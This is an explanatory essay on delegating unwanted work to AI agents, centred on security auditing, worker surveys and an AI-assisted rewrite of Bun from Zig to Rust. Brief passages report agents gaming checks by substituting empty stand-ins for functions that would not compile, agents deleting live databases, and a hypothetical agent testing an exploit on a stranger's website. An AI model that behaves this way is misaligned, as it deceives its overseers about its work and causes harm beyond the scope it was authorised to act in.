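# Handing tedious, dangerous or unwanted work to AI agents, with software security auditing as the main example

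## What it means to hand work to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. People can now give agents whole tasks that they find tedious, dangerous or unwelcome, whereas earlier software helped with single steps. The clearest example so far is security auditing, which means searching software for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

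An imaginary case is enough to explain most of the terms this subject needs. The owner of a small open-source library, which other programs use to decode and show image files, gives an agent a copy of the library one evening, with a few sentences of instruction and permission to run anything it needs inside that copy. In the morning she has a list of six suspected flaws. Each entry names a file and a line and explains what could go wrong, and four include a small image file that makes the decoder crash.

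### Model, scaffold and loop

The model is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It has no memory from one call to the next. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the model as answering one prompt and then stopping. The model cannot open a file or start a program, but it can write a request to do so in an agreed format, which other software has to carry out.

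That other software, called the scaffold, gives the model standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, runs the commands the model generates and feeds the output back. Hugging Face splits it in two, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop and determines when it stops, but notes that usage varies and that some products call the whole thing a harness. For most purposes, "scaffold" can cover both. Two products with the same model can behave quite differently because their scaffolds differ, so a claim about what "a model" can do is usually about the model and scaffold together.

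*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describes the agent's work as a repeating cycle of observing, reasoning and acting. In the image library, the model might start the night with the instruction and a list of files, and plan to begin with the code that reads image headers, since a stranger controls what a header contains. That code multiplies width by height by four to work out how much memory to reserve. If the width and height are large enough, the product doesn't fit in the space the computer allots to it and wraps round to a small value, so the decoder would reserve too little memory and write past the end of it.

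To test this guess, the model writes a script that produces an image with an enormous width, and the scaffold compiles the library and runs it on that image. The library doesn't crash, because an earlier check rejects any width above a limit. The scaffold returns the error message to the model, which looks for other routes to the same multiplication and finds that animated images skip the check. The next test file crashes the decoder, and the flaw goes on the list.

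A night of work produces more text than the model can take in at once, so scaffolds often record, outside the model, what the agent has scanned and which guesses failed. Some also divide the work among several agents that pass messages to each other.

Researchers use the word "agent" loosely. Nie and colleagues found it applied to anything from a single model with a tool to a team of planners, executors and critics. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent broadly, as anything that can sense its surroundings and act on them by itself to pursue a goal, which includes some robots with arms. Security researchers use the word more narrowly, based on how much of the task the system does alone.

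### Tasks, jobs and delegation

The audit is a task with a beginning, an end and something to hand in. The owner's job is much wider, and includes reviewing other people's changes, answering users, deciding which features to drop and taking the blame when a release breaks something. Handing over the audit removes one task from that job but adds another, because somebody has to read the agent's list.

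She could have used the same model as an assistant. She would paste in a function that worried her, ask for an opinion, think about the answer and choose the next function herself. She would still be doing the audit, with the model's help. When she hands the audit over, she sets the goal and the limits beforehand and the agent picks the steps.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf, and points out that agents work from vague instructions, which leaves them a lot of discretion. "Audit this library", for example, leaves open whether the agent may download other software, whether the library's dependencies count as part of the library, and how sure the agent should be before it lists a flaw.

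Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a project takes more than dividing it up and handing out the pieces. It also means transferring authority and settling who is responsible for the work and who answers for the outcome. It is easy to give an AI agent authority to run commands, but accountability seems to stay with the person or company behind it. Gabriel and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022. In February 2024, a tribunal held the airline to the offer. One ruling about a chatbot settles little about agents in general, but the library owner would be unwise to expect anyone to accept "the agent did it" as an excuse.

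### How much the agent does alone

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles and includes the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels of driving automation. *SoK* (2026), a preprint survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, adapts the driving levels to security research. Both the driving and security scales define each level by the part of the task that remains with the human.

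| Level | What the system does | The image-library audit at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The owner reads and tests the code herself |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action | The owner pastes in a function, gets an opinion and runs her own tests |
| A2 | Performs specific steps that a person lays down | The owner orders a test program for the header reader, then decides what to test next |
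| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck | The agent runs the audit, but only after the owner has made the library compile, or it stalls at 2 a.m. and waits for her |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without any human intervention | The owner names the library in the evening and finds the list in the morning |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works across many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures | The agent decides which libraries deserve an audit and moves from one to the next for weeks |

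Lbath and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems at A3 and above. A4 is the level at which a person can leave the agent to work unattended overnight, and they judge that agents have already reached it on real software.

Suppose the owner spends the next morning checking the six entries and throws out two. The audit still ran at A4. A person checking the results afterwards does not lower the level, because Lbath and colleagues need that check to measure how often the results are correct. If she had got up in the night to repair a broken build, the audit would have run at A3.

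Autonomy and correctness are separate scales in this scheme, but a system reaches an autonomy level only if most of what it delivers is correct. An agent that runs unattended overnight and delivers mostly false alarms has therefore not reached A4. The scheme also has separate levels for finding a flaw, confirming it, fixing it and checking the fix, so one system can be at different levels for different tasks.

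*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes measures of autonomy based on task performance, the agent's role and the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, running from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An owner whose agent must wake her before any risky action is an approver, while one who can only watch is an observer. These roles describe how somebody has set a system up, so the same model can sit at different levels in different setups, whereas the A-scale records what a system has demonstrably done. Approvers can disengage and give meaningless approvals, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent this as an open question. It is also unclear where someone who repeatedly approves requests without reading them belongs on either scale.

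### The words of a security audit

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave wrongly. If the library renders reds slightly too orange, that is a bug, but it doesn't affect anyone's security. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break the software's security. The faulty multiplication is a vulnerability if someone who supplies a crafted image can use the stray write to take control of the program that opens it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the flaw can be in the design as well as in the code. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the software's maintainers, who in open source are often unpaid volunteers, do not know about it.

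Security researchers used automated tools long before language models. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Static analysis means inspecting code without running it, for instance to trace whether a program uses a number from an untrusted file to request memory without checking it first. Both methods scale to large codebases, but they take considerable expertise to configure and interpret, according to CSET, and many of the possible flaws they report are false alarms. An agent can use both methods. For example, it can write the small program that a fuzzer needs to reach a particular function, run the fuzzer and sort through the crashes.

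A proof of vulnerability is an input or procedure that shows a reported flaw is real. The owner has four image files that may serve as proofs, but a file that crashes the decoder does not always reveal a flaw an attacker can exploit. Triage is deciding whether a report is true, how serious it is and what to do about it. The two entries without a crashing file will probably take her the longest to triage.

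She needs patches for the real flaws, meaning changes to the code that remove them. An easy mistake is to make the library reject the one crafted image but leave the faulty multiplication in place, where a slightly different image could trigger it. Lbath and colleagues therefore count a patch as correct only if it removes the cause without breaking the software. They require the patched software to pass the tests and run cleanly on the crashing file, but they don't consider that sufficient.

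A vulnerability that becomes public can receive an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. The catalogue holds one record per vulnerability, as OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains, and organisations around the world assign the identifiers and publish the records. The identifier is meant to let different people be confident they are discussing the same flaw, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*. A count of CVE records therefore covers only disclosed vulnerabilities, and nobody knows how many exist in total in the code that people run.

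### Telling the maintainer first

If all six flaws are in her own code, the owner can fix them and publish a new version. But if one is in a compression library that her code depends on and strangers maintain, disclosing it immediately would tell attackers about a flaw nobody has fixed, while keeping quiet would leave it unfixed, and anyone else who found it could exploit it.

The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainers and gives them a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, popularised the 90-day period, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. For example, the team's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, lists a flaw in Apple's macOS frameworks that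 the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

A released fix does not protect anyone until it reaches their device. After the compression library is patched, the image library still has to adopt the patch, and then so does every program that contains the image library. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the early part of this delay the "upstream patch gap". From 2021 the team allowed for slow installation with a "90+30" rule, which gave users another 30 days to install the patch before the team published the details if the vendor had fixed the flaw within 90 days.

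In November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra month. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that it now publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and that this period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with possible extensions. Ninety days is still the usual period, but that may soon change.

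The argument over these deadlines depends on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw during the wait. The 90-day practice is based on the assumption that such discoveries are rare. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, and if that still held, keeping a flaw secret for a long time would add little risk. Project Zero and Anthropic both think that language models have made rediscovery much more likely. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden switch would give attackers unfixed flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects the pressure to make maintainers "burn out and give up".

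Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about how useful it is to withhold technical details after a patch. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing them in full, so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero considers such a wait close to pointless, because the patch already shows attackers where the flaw was.

### Three questions for the morning

The owner first wants to know whether the agent succeeded, which depends on how many of the six entries on her list are real flaws and how many flaws the agent missed.

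She also has to ask whether anyone can check the work. She can check four of the entries by running the crashing files that came with them. The other two need an expert's judgement, and she can't use the list to find out whether any flaws were missed. Tomašev and colleagues call this property of a task its verifiability. A person can delegate a highly verifiable task, such as a mathematical proof, without much trust in whoever does it, but a task that is hard to verify, such as open-ended research, requires either a trustworthy delegate or expensive supervision.

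Another question is whether the agent stayed within its scope, meaning the systems she authorised it to touch and the actions she authorised it to take. The autonomy scale does not measure this, since an A4 agent can work inside a sealed copy of one library or with access to the whole internet. Nie and colleagues observe that a good final result does not show it either. If the agent had tried its crashing image on a stranger's website to see whether the flaw worked there too, the owner could have received the same list.

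## What makes work tedious, dangerous or undesirable

The owner of the image library may hand over her audit because reading decoder code bores her. A bomb-disposal team sends in a robot because the work can kill people. Plenty of people would be ashamed to collect debts, even though the work is rarely deadly and may not be boring.

Tedious work is repetitive and gives workers little control over how they do it. Dangerous work injures people or puts them at risk of harm. Undesirable work is work that the people doing it would rather be rid of, for reasons that can include tedium, danger, shame and low pay. But some people enjoy dangerous work, and many want to keep a tedious job.

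### Dull, dirty and dangerous

Roboticists often describe the work that machines should take over as "dull, dirty and dangerous". Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, trace the phrase to a Japanese expression, the "3Ks", for jobs that mostly went to migrants and lower-class workers. Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, collected 919 peer-reviewed robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that mention it. Only 25 (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7%) named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Others named whole fields, such as "home care" or "space exploration", without saying which parts of the work were dull or dirty. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that many roboticists rely on their own impressions of other people's jobs, so the team took its definitions from social scientists, who have studied those jobs.

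They define dangerous work as occupations or tasks that result in injury or a risk of harm. The usual measure is the number of injuries per 10,000 workers, but a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the work is safe. Some studies estimate that administrative databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries. Workers may be afraid to tell a supervisor they were hurt. Many systems count an injury only if it leads to time off, which some workers can't afford to take. Others get treatment outside the compensation scheme, or never connect an illness with their job.

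Rates for small occupations also vary a lot from year to year. Very few people train elephants, so a couple of deaths would make it one of the deadliest jobs in the country, although in most years nobody dies. Another tool, the job exposure matrix, avoids some of these problems. It is a table that rates how heavily each job exposes people to each hazard. It can include psychological hazards, such as heavy demands and little control over the work, which don't necessarily lead to accidents.

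Social scientists call work "dirty" when it carries a physical, social or moral taint. Physical taint comes from contact with things like garbage, death or sewage, as in the work of janitors and morticians. Prison officers have a social taint because they deal with stigmatised people, and chauffeurs because they serve others. Moral taint attaches to work that people regard as sinful, deceptive or intrusive, such as debt collecting. The stigma depends on who is judging. Funeral directors and butchers both handle dead bodies, but Americans hold funeral directors in fairly high regard and butchers in fairly low regard. A machine that lifts the bins would spare a refuse collector some of the physical dirt, but it might not reduce the stigma of the job.

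Dull work is repetitive and lacks autonomy. Outsiders are bad at recognising it, so only the people doing the work can say how much of it they would give up. Nakajima and colleagues describe women in India who walk miles to gather firewood. For some of the women, the walk is an essential time for company and mutual support, though it looks like drudgery to an outsider. An outsider in an electrician's workshop can likewise mistake quiet concentration for boredom.

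### What workers say

The largest survey, Stanford's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), asked 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations about 844 tasks done on a computer. Each worker rated tasks from their own occupation, after thinking about whether they enjoyed the task and whether automation might cost them their job. They were asked, if an AI system could do the task completely, "how much do you want it to do it for you?", and answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

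For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Most of this support was mild, with only 7.1% of tasks averaging 4 or more. Another 6.2% averaged 2 or less. Workers who favoured automating a task could choose several reasons. The most common was freeing up time for high-value work, which appeared in 69.4% of responses, while 46.6% included repetitiveness and 25.5% included stress. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks got a positive rating, and some workers wanted help with the repetitive parts of their workflow but not with making the content.

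Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how much of each task agents could already do, and sorted the tasks into four zones. The "green light" zone holds tasks that workers want automated and agents can do, and the "red light" zone holds tasks that agents can do but workers want to keep. Tasks that workers want automated but agents can't yet do are research opportunities. The rest, which agents can't do and workers don't want automated, are low priority. The correlation between what workers wanted automated and what agents could do was only 0.17, so whether agents can do a task is a poor predictor of whether workers want to give it up. The expert ratings date from early 2025, and agents can probably now do some of the tasks listed as research opportunities.

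Tedium overlaps with a feeling that the work is pointless. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, tried to measure that feeling for single tasks. They drew on the writer David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who hold them consider worthless. In their survey, 202 US workers gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks. Workers said how far they agreed with five statements:

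- the task feels pointless
- nothing important would change if they stopped doing it
- it doesn't contribute to their organisation's goals
- they would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field
- they do it only for bureaucracy or appearances

Workers also answered an automation question nearly identical to the one in the Stanford survey. When a task scored one standard deviation higher on meaninglessness, their wish to hand it over was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale. They also thought more meaningless tasks needed less of their own involvement.

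A task can feel meaningless and still be useful. One nurse found recording patients' vital signs less meaningful than interpreting diagnostic tests, but a doctor may rely on those records. Ghia and colleagues also make this point, noting that tasks that feel empty can serve compliance or accountability. They found that workers preferred a fast, simple agent for such tasks and cared less about whether it could explain itself. That preference is understandable, but it could leave mistakes undiscovered, since nobody wants to look at this work.

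*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 202 workers and 171 tasks to examine which kinds of work AI is likely to affect. It classed a task as "exposed" if current or near-term AI could plausibly do it or greatly speed it up, judged by an index built from patents. Workers rated the tasks on 33 items about meaning, status and well-being, and the language model GPT-4o then produced similar ratings for 10,131 tasks. Exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, meeting people in person and building relationships.

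If that is right, AI may take over some of the parts of work that people like. But the researchers counted differences as small as 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and most of the ratings are a language model's estimates of what workers would say. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with only human ratings, all seven significant differences except the one for creativity held up, so the results for happiness and freedom are more convincing. The study doesn't contradict Ghia and colleagues, who asked what workers would like to give away, and it fits the weak correlation in the Stanford data.

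People make similar distinctions outside work. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. Each participant considered nine of 45 imagined uses of an AI agent, one from each area of life, and rated "how much of the task" they would want it to do. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than mental health, physical health or professional ones. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted to delegate less, while those who trusted the agent or expected to save money wanted to delegate more.

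Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person stays involved. Their coding of the written answers only partly supports this. About 66% of the answers asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the agent to do the task itself (an answer could count as both), but only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule. Some people may have taken that right for granted.

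All four studies recruited people in the United States, largely online, and the three about occupations focused on computer work. They therefore cover hardly any of the physical jobs that the phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous" originally described. They are more relevant to software auditing, although none of the results above is specifically about security auditing.

### The argument for handing it over

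The usual case for automating unwanted work depends on four claims: people dislike the work, an agent can do it well enough, the people who did it end up better off, and the work left for people is no worse. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

Riek and Irani, a roboticist and a social scientist, argue that many jobs are dull or dirty only because of the conditions. Caring for children or old people can be safe and rewarding if the carer has proper equipment, enough time and decent pay, and a repetitive job becomes more interesting when workers control the pace or mix it with other tasks. Riek and Irani accept that robots are well suited to highly toxic and dangerous jobs, such as clearing mines or hazardous waste. But they often hear technologists justify automating other jobs by saying that no one wants them anyway. Many people in such jobs need the wage and risk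 losing it if they complain, and oil rig workers, sanitation workers and gravediggers usually see themselves positively. On this view, people who call a job undesirable have often never done it, and the remedy is to improve the job.

The surveys partly answer this objection, because workers themselves named many tasks they would happily give up. But they were judging individual tasks, and a worker who wants an AI system to fill in timesheets may not want it to take the whole job. Shao and colleagues also did not offer better conditions as an alternative in their question. The claim seems sound for many tasks and a few extreme jobs, but much weaker for whole occupations.

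Some workers doubt that an AI agent can do the work well enough. In the Stanford survey, 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work, and 45% of those said they didn't trust its accuracy or reliability. Riek and Irani add that a machine can perform the task as described and still fail at the job. A Japanese nursing home put a patient-lifting robot in the closet within days because residents found it uncomfortable and the carers valued caring with their own hands. A defender of automation can reply that software, unlike a patient, can't be physically hurt, and that agents have improved quickly since early 2025. But their performance varies greatly from task to task.

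**The people who did the work may not end up better off.** Riek and Irani dispute the optimistic view that automation will give these workers better jobs, or at least more free time. They respond that for 30 years it has displaced workers faster than it has created new work for them. They also note that when demand for low-paid workers falls, middle-paid jobs don't open up for them. Retraining is the standard answer, but in a McKinsey survey of more than 300 executives, most called it extremely important and very few had invested in it. A promise that AI will assist workers without replacing them may not hold either. Human-resources staff at JP Morgan Chase and perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise worked closely with AI tools for a year, and by the end had unwittingly automated key parts of their own jobs.

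Automating tedious work may not give people more free time. Washing machines and refrigerators did not reduce the hours that American women spent on housework, because standards of cleanliness rose. People could likewise spend as many hours on auditing as before if an audit takes only a night of computer time and users come to expect a new one for every library each month.

The most persuasive reply is that the outcome depends on who controls the machines, and some of Riek and Irani's own evidence supports it. At a workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, managers send specifications to skilled machinists, who have strong unions and decide how to use the automated tools. At the American firms Caterpillar and John Deere, engineers dictated each step, and product quality suffered. These are a journalist's observations of a few factories, so they show that automation can go well for workers, but not how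 often it does. An unpaid open-source maintainer is in an easier position than most employees because she has no wage to lose and no manager to give her more work in the time she saves.

Refuse collectors enjoy the variety of their work, the company of the crew and the people they meet on their routes, even though the job is dangerous and appears dull. In the United States, they suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average rate. Among collectors, 57% say they continually make repetitive motions, and only 39% say they are free to set their own tasks, priorities or goals.

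The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends garbage trucks with an automated arm that lifts the bins. These should prevent many back injuries, but the driver works alone, controlling the arm with a joystick from the cab. Cameras and sensors on the truck may also leave the driver feeling watched. Nakajima and colleagues point out that making the job safer can also make it duller and lonelier.

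Many collectors might accept that exchange to protect their backs, and it would be odd to keep a job dangerous to preserve the conversation. But somebody has to ask them, and designers could look for ways to prevent injuries without leaving the driver alone. In office work, a worker who chooses which tasks to hand over will probably keep the enjoyable ones. If a manager chooses the tasks that are easiest to automate, the findings of Ranjit and colleagues suggest that some of the enjoyable ones may go first. For a software maintainer, handing over the search for flaws can leave more reports to judge.

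### Three hard cases

Content moderators review posts, pictures and videos flagged by users or software, which can include footage of killings and child abuse. The work can cause serious psychological harm without any physical danger. It is dangerous under the broad definition, which includes any risk of harm, but injury statistics probably exclude this harm. The International Labour Organization defines an occupational injury as the result of an "unexpected and unplanned occurrence", and a moderator's exposure to such material is a planned part of every shift. A job exposure matrix that included psychological hazards could record this exposure.

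The case for handing moderation to AI is therefore strong, but if a company replaces its moderators with a model, other people may have to look at the same sort of material to train it. Nakajima and colleagues list both moderation and data labelling as "ghost work", labour that customers never see but online services depend on. According to Riek and Irani, most AI systems need people to label examples and check outputs. Fewer people might see the material in total, but a fall in the number of moderators would not prove that.

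Bug hunting shows how much the definition of dull work depends on autonomy. A freelance researcher who picks her own targets, follows her hunches and collects a bounty for each flaw has a lot of autonomy, so her work isn't dull by that definition, even if it involves many hours of repetitive reading. An employee who must get through 300 static-analysis warnings by Friday, most of them false alarms, has very little, though he may have the same skills and even be looking at the same code. An agent that could do both jobs would relieve the employee, if he kept his job, and compete with the freelancer for her income. A good deal of auditing would displace nobody, because many small libraries have never had a security audit, either for lack of money or lack of time.

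The last case is a clerk who types invoices into a database all day, finds it mind-numbing and needs the money. Asked how much she would like an AI system to do it "for you", she might well answer "entirely", assuming she would keep her job and do something else. But if invoices are all she does, she could lose her job. She can dislike the task and still want the job, and surveys may struggle to separate the two. Shao and colleagues found that workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks when they feared for their jobs, and warn that some may have hidden their real views for the same reason. The typing is undesirable in the sense that she would give it up if her pay stayed the same. Whether she would gain from losing it depends on what other work she could get and what it would pay, which can't be inferred from how dull she finds the invoices.

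## Which kinds of work agents could take over

Processing invoices would suit an AI agent well, whether or not the clerk who does it wants to give it up. The invoices are already digital, the columns have to add up, and somebody can correct a wrong entry before the company pays. The form explains what goes in each box, and each invoice takes a few minutes. A task that lacks any of these features is harder to hand over, even if everyone who does it hates it.

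### Five conditions

The agent has to be able to reach everything the task requires. The owner of the image library can meet this condition for her audit by putting the code, a compiler and the existing tests in one folder. A factory manager who wants to know why a pump keeps failing may find it harder to meet. If the repair history is in a paper notebook and the best clue is a noise that only the night shift hears, an agent can only guess from what is on the computer.

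The task also needs a checker, a way to tell whether a result is right without redoing the work. If a program has good tests, developers can use them to check a translation of it into another programming language. Freelance design work often has no such checker. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of the same name, in which people compare agents' work on 240 real commissions from 23 freelance fields with work by paid professionals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the benchmark's developers tried to replace these people with an AI judge. They tuned the judge until its overall acceptance rate on older models' work matched the human rate. It then accepted 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25%.

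One of those commissions called for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it to notice that the picture didn't come from the model, and current agents are weak at that kind of work.

In work given to agents, mistakes should do little harm or be easy to undo. A wrong guess about a flaw in the image library wastes a little computer time, because the agent is working on a copy. A cryptocurrency payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) also cites incidents in which agents deleted live databases.

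Tasks that depend on little unwritten context are easier to hand over. Copying figures from a company's annual report into a fixed set of fields is a good candidate, since the report and the list of fields contain nearly everything the agent has to know. Deciding which old image formats a software library should drop is harder to hand over, because the library's owner may remember that a hospital archive still uses one of them but may never have written that down.

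Finally, the task has to fit the length of work that agents can sustain. A long translation can meet this condition because an agent can take one file at a time and compare it with the original. Redesigning a whole program is harder to divide, since a bad decision in the first week can spoil everything built on it. But the hours a person would need do not reliably predict whether an agent will succeed. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents' success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the human working time rose. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

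People can often change a task so that it meets more of the conditions, by writing down the missing context, giving the agent a copy to work on, or dividing the work into pieces. For a small task, this preparation may take longer than the task itself.

### Six kinds of work compared

| Work | Reach | Checker | Cost of mistakes | Unwritten context | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security auditing | Good, given the code and a place to run it | Good for many reported flaws, poor for missed ones | Low inside a sealed copy | Some | An agent can work through the code in parts |
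| Moving old code to a new language | Good | Good if thorough tests exist | Low until release | Some, in undocumented behaviour | Long, but easy to divide |
| Sorting security alerts | Fair, as records may be spread over many systems | Poor for dismissed alerts | High for a missed attack | A lot | Short |
| Content moderation | Good for the post, poorer for the events around it | Poor where experienced people disagree | Mixed, as a platform can restore a post but can't recall copies | A lot | Short |
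| Screening documents or research papers | Good, apart from papers behind paywalls | Fair, using papers already known to be relevant | Moderate, as a wrongly excluded paper may disappear from view | Little if the criteria are clear | Short for each document |
| Nuclear clean-up | Only through a robot | Fair, using cameras and radiation readings | High | A lot in old buildings | Depends on the robot as well as the agent |

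These are judgements about a typical case. A well-documented example supports the entries for code translation, while those in the last four rows come from reasoning about the work and are less certain.

### Moving Bun to a new language

Bun is a widely used program for running and building software written in JavaScript. Until 2026 its main code was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. If they forget to release memory, the program gradually uses more of it. If they release it twice, or use it after releasing it, the program may crash or become vulnerable to attack. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects code that contains many of these mistakes.

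In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating the code in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't an independent source.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and the model turned this discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of memory had to last. After a trial on three files, Sumner set agents to work on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers could not see the translator's reasoning and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. At the busiest times, 64 copies of the model were working at once.

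About two minutes into the first attempt at the full translation, agents started using version-control commands that interfered with each other's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile. He dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions and letting them redo the work. Lbath and colleagues designed their autonomy scale for security tasks, but by analogy the port was closer to A3 than A4, because one engineer watched and intervened for most of the 11 days.

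Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. None had been skipped or deleted, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

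The tests covered only situations that somebody had thought of, and they missed at least 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now didn't. In one, a line of code had run in every Zig build, but the nearly identical Rust line disappeared from the version meant for users. This broke automatic page reloading for some users, although developers' own builds worked. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded this limit, but evidently none of the tests did.

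Passing the tests also did not show that the new code was secure. After the merge, Bun's team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing of the parts that read files, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. About 4% of the Rust code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot guarantee that memory is handled correctly.

Sumner puts the cost of the model at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work. He says they would never have done it, because the team could not have stopped other work for that long. The practical alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig release. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which independently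 confirms that Anthropic had shipped the new version to users.

Bun is probably close to the best case for this kind of work. A company with a 30-year-old payroll program and no tests could also ask agents to translate it, but would struggle to tell whether the new program calculated everyone's overtime correctly. The company might first have to pay somebody to work out and write down what the old program does, which could be the most tedious part of the job.

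### Sorting alerts, posts and papers

Many companies run software that raises an alert when something looks suspicious, such as an employee logging in from a new country. An analyst then decides which alerts to investigate. An agent could look up the employee's previous logins and the device she used, but it may not know that she told her manager about a trip to Lisbon. The analyst loses a few minutes if the agent forwards a harmless login, but an attacker may stay inside the network for months if it dismisses a real break-in.

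Content moderation decisions are equally short, but experienced moderators can disagree about whether a sentence that looks like a threat is a real one, a joke between friends or a line from a song. If a checker compared the agent's answer with one moderator's opinion, the result would depend partly on which moderator was chosen.

Screening research papers is usually more suitable for agents because the people running a literature review can write down their criteria. If 100 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant, an agent that rejects every abstract is 99% accurate but misses all the relevant papers. The reviewers therefore need to know its recall, the share of relevant papers it kept.

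Reviewers could look for mistakes by reading some of the abstracts the agent rejected. If the agent keeps 200 and rejects 9,800, and the reviewers read 300 of the rejected ones at random without finding a relevant paper, the usual statistical rule of thumb lets them be 95% confident only that no more than about 1% of the rejected abstracts are relevant. That could be as many as 98 papers, so the agent could still have rejected nearly everything they wanted.

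A better method is to mix in papers that the reviewers already know are relevant and count how many the agent keeps. A security team can do something similar with staged attacks. Both methods work only if the known examples resemble the unknown ones, and attackers have good reason to make their attacks look different from known ones.

The agent could also sort the items by likely importance and leave people to work down the list. This saves less labour than letting it reject items, but a relevant paper ranked too low is still on the list, and somebody may get to it. For alerts, the delay can cause harm, so a security team would have to decide how far down the list to read.

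### Broad tests of office and freelance work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a much wider range of work. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks from O\*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five of their 41 models attempted each example, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9.

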